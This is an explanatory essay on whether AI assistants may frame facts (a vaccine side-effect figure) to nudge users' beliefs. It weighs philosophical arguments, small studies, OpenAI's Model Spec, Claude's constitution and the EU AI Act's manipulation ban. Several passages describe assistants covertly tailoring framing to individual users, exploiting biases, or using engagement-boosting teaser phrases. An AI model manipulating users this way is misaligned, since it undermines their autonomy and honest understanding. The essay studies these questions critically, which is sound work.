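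The user's permission helps here too. If she told the assistant to counteract her fear, her own decision is part of why she came to believe the truth. Enoch says that nudges feel problematic even when the person admits to being weak-willed, but someone can admit a weakness without asking for help with it.

On Enoch's account, the source of the wording may matter even when its effect is the same. A kind word from a colleague or the temperature of the room can influence a choice without undermining autonomy, and so can the position of the dishes if the owner was thinking only of profit. Whether an influence undermines autonomy depends on whether a good explanation of the choice would have to mention it, which varies with the context. An assistant that says "999 in 1,000" out of habit may therefore undermine autonomy less than one whose developer chose those words to change users' minds. The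 developer's motive would not make Ken's belief about the vaccine any better or worse, so this complaint is about how the developer treats him.

People may not notice such a loss. In *Label, Debunk, or Nudge?*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested on 123 people how AI could make health misinformation less credible. Nudging worked better on people with a greater need for control, which the researchers attributed to how much autonomy those people felt they had. If that result holds in larger samples, developers have a practical reason to prefer nudges to labels for such users. But these users could feel autonomous and still have lost some autonomy, as the man in the cafeteria probably would.

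### Does nudging make people lazier thinkers?

The philosopher Daniella Meehan argues that nudges hide bad habits of thought without curing them. Fratantonio, in *Can Epistemic Paternalistic Practice Make Us Better Epistemic Agents?*, quotes her comparison with a vase in bubble wrap, which is protected from breaking but is just as fragile once unwrapped. Meehan adds that nudges create a new vice, epistemic laziness, because people lose the ability to reason when they stop using it.

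Meehan relies on Evan Riley's view that nudges bypass people's rational reflection and so hinder their ability to think critically. Riley considers this a form of epistemic injustice, which means wronging someone in her capacity as a knower. He accepts that some nudges give people true information and start them reasoning, but he doesn't think this always makes those nudges permissible. A developer who chooses a reassuring frame because users misread the plain figure may be right about the average user, but a user who would have understood the figure could still reasonably feel patronised.

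Fratantonio agrees with Meehan that leading someone to the truth needn't make her a better thinker, but she applies this mainly to the stronger kind of paternalism that withholds evidence. She imagines Jenny, who believes whatever she reads, including fantasy novels. Jenny's parents remove every book except the history books, and she learns from one of them that the Second World War ended in 1945. Fratantonio thinks Jenny now knows this, since she believes it on good evidence and couldn't easily have been mistaken. But Jenny is just as gullible as before and would still believe a fantasy novel if someone lent her one.

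Fratantonio is more hopeful about nudges. Researchers disagree about the empirical question of whether their effects last. She also thinks Meehan's two complaints are in tension. If nudges can't change people's habits of thought, it is unclear how they could make people lazy, and if they can change those habits for the worse, perhaps they can also improve them.

The tension is less serious than it looks, because a nudge could fail to teach anything and still reduce practice, just as a plaster cast doesn't strengthen an arm but lets its muscles weaken from disuse. The weak point in Meehan's argument is the claim that a frame reduces practice. If a user would have accepted the alarming wording just as quickly, the reassuring wording hasn't replaced any thinking unless another answer, such as one that explained the two wordings, would have made her stop and think.

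The evidence of lost skill mostly concerns people who let an AI do their work for them. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48 per cent higher on practice assignments and 17 per cent lower on exams they took without it. Those students could have ChatGPT solve the problems for them. Reading a figure in one wording rather than another is a much smaller change than that, so the study is a better argument against relying on assistants for everything than against framing.

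### What do people keep when the assistant is gone?

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI*, tested whether help from a language model could improve people's reasoning afterwards. They showed 31 people nine real social media posts about climate change, each combining a map from a credible institution with a misleading headline. Participants rated three posts without help, then three with help, then three more without it, from −5 (not credible) to +5 (completely credible). In the middle phase, they could see credibility ratings and explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini and question either chatbot.

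| Phase | Average credibility rating | Change from the first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Before help | −1.20 | |
| With help | −2.29 | −1.09 |
| After help | −1.98 | −0.77 |

Participants kept about 70 per cent of their added scepticism after the chatbots' help ended. They also explained each rating in writing, and two coders classified the explanations. While they had help, participants referred more to evidence and less to what they already knew, and both changes partly lasted. They also paid more attention to emotional language and to whether a post made sense internally, but these gains shrank after the help ended.

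This is some evidence against the view that assistance can only hide people's weaknesses, but it is weak because the study had no control group. People might have become more careful just by judging nine posts in a row, and the last three posts may have been easier to see through than the first three. Every headline was misleading, so a participant who became suspicious of everything would have seemed to reason better. Liu, Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the extra scepticism as better calibration. A stronger study would include accurate headlines, give some people no help, and test everyone again weeks later.

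The chatbots also gave explanations, so this wasn't a test of nudging. In BIT's trial, by contrast, people who had used a chatbot were no better at resisting biases once it was gone. The two results are compatible, because learning to look for evidence in a post may be easier than learning to resist a bias. Neither result gives developers reason to expect a reassuring frame to teach users anything.

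### Sunstein's case for choice engines

Cass Sunstein thinks AI could make nudges more effective and more respectful. He proposes "choice engines", AI systems that help people make choices, such as which product to buy, while leaving every option open. Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, argues that such systems can preserve autonomy and respect people's dignity while making up for their biases and lack of information. He is especially concerned with "internalities", the harms that people impose on their future selves. Sunstein (2025), in *Brave New World?*, adds that people care about different things, which is a reason to insist on a high degree of freedom of choice.

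A nudge that is the same for everyone often doesn't help the people who need it. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) mentions research finding that warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who didn't have that problem and disliked the labels. Sunstein proposes using AI to fit the nudge to the person.

Miyazono's conditions seem to support him. In the earlier invented example, a cheerful wording caused 35 of 100 users to gain a true belief and 20 to lose one. An assistant that could tell these users apart would use the cheerful wording only with the 35, and would then meet the conditions for more individuals than any single wording could.

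Cosmos Institute objects that Sunstein overlooks how people learn to judge. It quotes John Stuart Mill's claim that our mental and moral powers, like muscles, "are improved only by being used". On this reading of Mill, people should make their own choices even when someone else would choose better, because that is how they develop judgement. After ten years of accepting the engine's advice, a person may still be free to ignore it but no longer know when she should. Cosmos Institute expects this to widen inequality, since people with strong habits of deliberation would use the engine as a tool while others would obey it.

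Another of its objections is that the engine has to decide what counts as a bias. Sunstein wants people to get what they would choose if they were well informed and unbiased. But if someone prefers cake tonight to a slimmer waist next year, the engine has to classify this as either a failure of self-control or a reasonable preference. That person may come to accept that classification, and then feel that the engine understands her perfectly.

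This objection is strong for choices about cake but weaker for beliefs about facts. Whether a vaccine harms 1 person in 1,000 doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a rational eater, and outsiders can check the engine's answer. An assistant that nudges only factual beliefs like this one is less open to the charge of making up its own standard. The charge applies again when a question has no agreed answer, or when the assistant decides how much risk a user ought to call "safe".

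### When one assistant advises everyone

Even an accurate assistant creates a problem if everyone uses the same one. Suppose doctors are right about a type of question 90 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A patient who asks three doctors and follows the majority will be right about 97 per cent of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). If all three instead repeat the advice of one assistant that is also right 90 per cent of the time, she will be right only 90 per cent of the time. When the assistant is wrong, she will hear three doctors agree, which makes the mistake harder to notice. Real doctors read the same textbooks, so their errors aren't independent and the difference is smaller, but there is still a difference.

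The Veridicality Condition doesn't capture this, because every user's chance of a true belief can rise even as their errors become more alike.

Koralus argues that people find and correct mistakes through what he calls decentralised adaptive learning. For example, scientists test one another's claims, and prices change as many buyers and sellers respond to events. A nudge always depends on somebody's model of the world, which may go out of date. Suppose a faulty batch made a vaccine more dangerous. If an assistant had reassured millions of people that severe reactions are very rare, some people who had one might attribute it to something else and never report it.

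Fitting the nudge to each user makes errors even harder to detect. Everyone in a shop can see the same warning label and argue about it. Koralus points out that if you see a warning and I don't, we have no shared experience to discuss, and a general notice that "our AI may contain nudges" would be as useless as a cookie banner. He concludes that personalised nudging conflicts with the transparency Sunstein himself demands. A developer could reduce the conflict by publishing the rule that decides who gets which wording and letting outsiders test it with many simulated users. But the rule would be easier to check if the assistant treated everyone alike.

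These problems can arise without bad intentions. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) discusses Claire, who grew up among racists and later learns that no scientific evidence supports their beliefs. She is free to change her mind, but AI could make this harder. A propagandist might target her, or a recommendation system might show her only people who agree with her. A system might also present a correlation between skin colour and success without explaining its causes. Coeckelbergh compares this with nudging, because it influences what Claire believes without forbidding her to believe anything.

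### What would make an assistant a trustworthy source?

One reply to the worry about authority is that people have always relied on others for most of what they know. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, note that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. If depending on experts is compatible with autonomy, relying on an assistant could be too, as long as the user has good reason to trust it.

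Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research propose that an AI system should be competent, falsifiable and epistemically virtuous. They also want technical systems that record where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience. Without these measures, they expect people to lose cognitive skills and warn of "epistemic drift". They write about systems that pursue knowledge with little human supervision, but the same three properties are useful for judging an assistant that answers questions about vaccines.

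A figure can easily meet these standards even when its framing doesn't. The user can look up whether the vaccine harms 1 person in 1,000, and a record of sources would help her, but she can't look up why the assistant first mentioned the 999 people it doesn't harm, or whether the assistant would have done the same for a dangerous medicine. For the choice of frame to be falsifiable, the developer would have to say in advance how the assistant words risks, so that others could check whether the assistant does what the developer said.

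Checking an answer elsewhere may also become less useful, because the article a user finds could be by the same model. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 per cent of recently published US news articles.

### Should assistants ask questions instead?

Koralus thinks developers should give up nudging as a model and build assistants that help people inquire. His ideal is a good philosophy tutor. The tutor's opinions influence which questions she raises, but she doesn't try to make students agree with her. She makes sure they have faced the main difficulties and can defend whatever they end up believing. If one of her questions changes a student's mind, the new view belongs to the student, just as it would if the student had thought of the question.

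Koralus describes the goal as "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for a question. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would keep it no matter which questions she considered from an appropriate range. She doesn't have to consider them all, as long as she would keep her judgement if she did and she responds to a good question when one comes up.

An assistant discussing the vaccine might give the rate of side effects and then ask, "How does that compare with the risk from the disease?" Like a boost, this question could also help the user think about the next medicine. It answers much of Enoch's objection, because the user's own reasoning would help explain why she was right.

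Questions have frames too. "Have you considered how rare severe side effects are?" and "Have you considered what it would be like to be the one person in 1,000?" are both fair questions, but the first directs attention to the low risk and the second to the harm. Koralus concedes that questions can be manipulative. He imagines someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A delivery app shows her the question "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?", and she chooses something else for fear of missing out, a reason she wouldn't endorse if she stopped to think. Koralus concludes that the form of a sentence can't guarantee that it won't manipulate the user, and that the assistant itself has to aim at the truth and at helping the user reach a stable view.

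His idea of equilibrium does suggest a better test than asking whether another wording would have changed the user's mind, which doesn't distinguish between frames. A researcher could give users an answer, ask them a question that stresses the opposite side, and count how many change their minds. Suppose 70 of 100 users believe the vaccine is safe after reading the reassuring sentence, and 15 of those 70 change their minds when asked to imagine being the person harmed. If only 4 change their minds after an answer that already raised that thought, that answer produced more stable beliefs.

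Stable beliefs can still be false. Koralus accepts that a tutor and a student may end up with different views that are both in equilibrium, which is fine in philosophy but worrying if one of them wrongly believes that a vaccine causes infertility. Questions, like boosts, depend on users' attention, so they could produce fewer true beliefs about a vaccine than a reassuring frame would.

Someone also has to decide which questions are appropriate. To avoid putting one company in charge, Koralus wants users to own and control their assistants and to choose sets of questions from communities of truth-seekers they want to join. This would make errors less uniform, but it would offer little protection to someone in Claire's position, because the community she grew up in has its own list of questions and she might well pick that list first.

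## What do developers' rules and the law allow?

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their assistants should behave, and the European Union has banned some kinds of manipulative AI since February 2025. All three texts limit how an assistant may influence its users, but only in general terms. It therefore takes some interpretation to decide whether an assistant may choose the wording "999 in 1,000 people have no severe side effects" because users overestimate the risk.

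### Is a frame a matter of tone or of objectivity?

OpenAI often revises its document, the Model Spec, and announced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists the five values that now organise it: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully live up to these values.

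OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in its version of 27 October 2025, gives each rule a level of authority. Only OpenAI can change rules at the top two levels. Developers or users can change the rules below these, which are defaults. Some defaults change only on an explicit instruction, but a hint is enough to override the weakest, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the current version.

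The levels matter for framing because OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) counts tone and style as guidelines but requires an explicit instruction to override objectivity. A reassuring frame could belong in either category. A nervous-sounding question is enough to justify the frame if it is only a warm way of stating a fact, but if it is a slant, the user or developer has to ask for it. OpenAI set the stricter rule because a change of factual stance should be visible. A frame chosen to change someone's estimate of a risk seems closer to a change of factual stance than to a friendly greeting, but the distinction between style and objectivity doesn't settle which category it belongs in.

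The rules on selective emphasis don't settle the question either. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version in 2025, says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, that version prohibited steering users by emphasising some key perspectives and omitting others. For instance, an assistant asked about climate policy should give both economic and environmental arguments. An assistant that never mentioned a vaccine's rare side effects would break this rule. It is less clear that the positive frame would break it, since that frame omits no perspective and users can work out the negative figure by subtracting 999 from 1,000. The rule apparently targeted emphasis framing, not the choice between two equivalent wordings of one figure.

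### Frames fitted to one user

The current version is stricter about slanting an answer to suit a particular user. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that ChatGPT should not secretly steer its answers based on what it knows about the user. A user who has called herself a committed Democrat should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless she has explicitly asked for a partisan view. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that the model may not infer such a preference from a guess about what she wants to hear.

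Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a user fears vaccines and chooses the reassuring wording for her alone. This resembles the Democrat's case, although the aim is to correct her view rather than flatter it. The Model Spec therefore seems to leave less room for Sunstein's personalised nudges than for a single frame for everybody.

OpenAI also warns against paternalism. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it says that a model undermines someone's agency when it privately decides what she "really" wants and substitutes its own judgement for hers. The model can point out overlooked consequences or suggest that she think again before sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide on reflection as a decision she has already made. OpenAI agrees with Chwang that hypothetical approval cannot replace actual approval.

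A user who has asked for help is in a different position. Clubic describes someone who told ChatGPT to stop her ordering sweets on impulse. If she asks for a chocolate fondant, the model should check with her once and place the order if she confirms. If she wants cupcakes for her child's class, it should not ask. By analogy, a user who has asked for calm wording about medical risks could get the reassuring frame, but the assistant should give her the blunt figure if she asks for it. It also shouldn't assume she wants calm wording when she is writing a report on vaccine safety.

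Another example comes close to requiring disclosure. According to Infobae, when ChatGPT helps someone compare job offers, it may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. An assistant that followed this example would tell the frightened user that it had mentioned the unharmed people first because of what she had said about her fear.

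The most natural reading is more permissive when everyone gets the same frame. The assistant may put the 999 first if the answer is accurate and leaves out nothing important. It doesn't have to give both wordings or explain its choice, but it must be honest if the user asks. This is an inference from rules about other cases, and someone who considers the frame a departure from objectivity could reasonably conclude the opposite.

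### Whose agenda?

The Model Spec covers motives more fully than Miyazono's conditions do. OpenAI's own goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative. A model would be doing so if it chose the cheerful wording to raise vaccination rates because it judged that society would benefit. OpenAI also promises to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That promise covers the earlier case in which training rewarded whatever wording kept people chatting.

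A developer's commitment about its aims doesn't guarantee what users will read. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that an update on 16 March 2026 reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in the GPT-5.3 Instant model. Such phrases tempt people to send another message, and they can appear even if nobody at the company wanted them.

Businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models have more freedom, because they can explicitly override the default of objectivity. OpenAI gives them broad latitude and trusts that those that restrict their users too much will lose customers. A vaccine manufacturer could presumably run an openly promotional chatbot that always used the positive frame. It could not use the model to manipulate people, which OpenAI forbids in every product. According to Maginative, it also could not present the chatbot as neutral while secretly promoting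 an agenda. A business that breaks OpenAI's policies may lose access to the models.

OpenAI promises never to use system messages, its standing instructions to the model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself. Users may not know that these messages exist, so they would find it hard to detect a breach. The promise also doesn't cover a slant that the model picked up in training, which no system message would reveal.

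### Which influences does Claude's constitution allow?

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The constitution is fairly specific about influence, although Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. Claude may change people's minds by sharing evidence, giving demonstrations and making sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases, or otherwise bypass someone's rational agency.

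The constitution also allows Claude to choose what to emphasise and to frame things compassionately, but Claude must not create a false impression on purpose, even through selective framing or technically true statements. A positive frame that corrects an exaggerated fear passes this test because it leaves a more accurate impression. To that extent, Anthropic's rule resembles the Veridicality Condition.

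The rule about biases is harder to satisfy. The reassuring sentence is a legitimate way to share evidence if it works because it helps users see how rare the harm is. But if it works only because people like the sound of "no severe side effects", Claude would be exploiting a bias. Miyazono's second condition can allow this when every other wording would also have exploited a bias. The constitution has no such exception, though Anthropic could hardly expect Claude to avoid an influence that comes with every wording.

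Anthropic also gives Claude a version of the publicity test, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. A frame that corrects an exaggerated fear would pass, but passing doesn't show that a frame is acceptable, because it could still exploit a bias. The constitution also doesn't require Claude to volunteer an explanation of its framing every time.

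The constitution's guidance on epistemic autonomy asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, be wary of promoting its own views, and respect people's right to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. Anthropic is concerned about scale because one model talks to a vast number of people. It accepts that relying on a good doctor or encyclopedia can be healthy if people's trust depends on how reliable the source is. An answer with both wordings serves these aims better than one with only the positive frame, so the constitution favours giving both without strictly requiring it.

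These rules fit deliberate choices of wording best. If Claude's wording is only a habit from its training text, Claude has no hidden method to disclose. Anthropic is then responsible for noticing the habit and deciding whether it misleads people.

### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies from selling or using an AI system when four things are true together:

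- **Technique:** the system uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- **Distortion:** the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- **Decision:** people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- **Harm:** this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

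The reassuring vaccine sentence isn't subliminal, because the user reads it consciously, and it is hard to call a true and complete figure deceptive. Whether the sentence is "purposefully manipulative" is more debatable, because philosophers disagree widely about manipulation. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the ban, which don't bind courts, extend that phrase to systems that learned manipulative techniques from their training data or from people's feedback. Under the guidelines, a company can't escape the ban just because nobody designed the technique.

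Unlike Miyazono's conditions, which are only about belief, the second and third elements concern behaviour. A user who becomes too confident about a vaccine but doesn't act on it has taken no decision, so the ban doesn't protect her. The words "materially" and "appreciably" exclude slight effects. A frame that leads five more people in 100 to the right belief may well not impair anyone's ability to decide, and could improve it.

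The clearest reason a truthful, helpful frame normally falls outside the ban is that it is unlikely to cause significant harm. Someone who gets a safe vaccine because of a cheerful sentence is probably better off. In its guidelines, the Commission considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people give up habits such as smoking. Quitting may be unpleasant for a while, but the Commission doesn't regard this as significant harm because the health benefits outweigh it. If a subliminal technique can fall outside the ban for this reason, a visible sentence about a safe vaccine should easily do so too.

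The guidelines also distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. A persuader may appeal to emotion as well as reason, as long as she is open about what she is doing, gives accurate and relevant information, and leaves people able to assess it and choose freely. A developer who hides the purpose of a frame doesn't fully meet that description, but that isn't illegal under this article unless the other elements are present too.

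All of these elements could be present in the sale of a dangerous product. Suppose a medicine severely harms 50 people in 1,000, and its seller tunes an assistant to say whatever gets worried patients to take it. The assistant tells them that 950 in 1,000 have no severe side effects. This is true, but a true statement can still break the ban, because the Act lists manipulative techniques separately from deceptive ones. A regulator would still have to show that the wording appreciably impaired patients' judgement and changed their decisions, which would be difficult if the figure alone might have persuaded them. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

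The ban is also poorly suited to influence that builds up slowly. Krook accepts that the Act covers significant harm that accumulates over time, but doubts that it will prevent the harm done by long, manipulative conversations with chatbots. A therapeutic chatbot might reinforce a depressed user's low mood for months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook therefore also considers data protection, consumer protection and medical device law. An assistant that framed every medical answer a little too cheerfully would raise the same difficulty. No single sentence would do significant harm, and it would be hard to tell which one had led a user to ignore a symptom.

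### How the rules compare with the two conditions

| | Truth of the resulting belief | Rationality of the resulting belief | Means of influence | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyazono's conditions | Must become more likely | Must not get worse | Not considered | Not considered |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Indirectly, through accurate and objective answers | Indirectly, by helping users reflect | No manipulation or hidden agenda | Separate rules |
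| Claude's constitution | No deliberate false impressions | No bypassing of rational agency | Evidence, argument, and accurate and relevant appeals | Separate rules |
| EU ban | Not considered in itself | Only if the ability to decide is appreciably impaired | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Must be significant |

None of the three rulebooks requires anyone to measure what users believe afterwards, so they are far easier to apply than Miyazono's conditions. But an assistant could obey all three rulebooks and still leave many users with a false belief.

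### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests, on 25 March 2026. The tests aim to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible, with a few example scenarios for each. OpenAI also published a chart of its models' compliance with each section over time, which it believes shows real and broad improvement. It acknowledges a small bias, because the tests judged older models by rules written after their release.

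A score for a whole section is weak evidence of how a model frames information. A model could do well on objectivity by giving both sides of a debate about tax, and still put the reassuring half of every medical statistic first. The tests also predate the October rewrite. According to its release notes, OpenAI had clarified in August how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That rule is relevant when users ask why a vaccine's dangers are being hidden.

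Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have answers that several principles support at once, so they don't show the model or the reader what to do when principles conflict. They do conflict in the vaccine question, because objectivity favours giving both wordings while care for a frightened user favours the gentler one. Developers would learn more about framing from a worked answer to a hard case like this than from the general rule.

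The rule against covert personalisation is easier to test. A researcher could set up 200 accounts whose stored memories describe a fear of vaccines and 200 whose memories don't, ask the same question from each, and count how often the answer mentions the unharmed people first. If this happened in 80 per cent of answers to the first group and 50 per cent of answers to the second, the model would be adapting its framing to the user. The researcher would then read the answers to see whether the model had disclosed this. The test would need no human participants, but it would show only whether the model had followed the rule, not how the framing affected anyone's beliefs.

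Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a dangerous capability. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets out when a model needs extra safeguards, and since September 2025 it has included models powerful enough that someone could misuse them to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Tests for this capability look for the most a model can do when someone wants it to manipulate people. They aren't meant to detect a habit of reassuring people about medicines, which a model could have even if it were incapable of large-scale manipulation.
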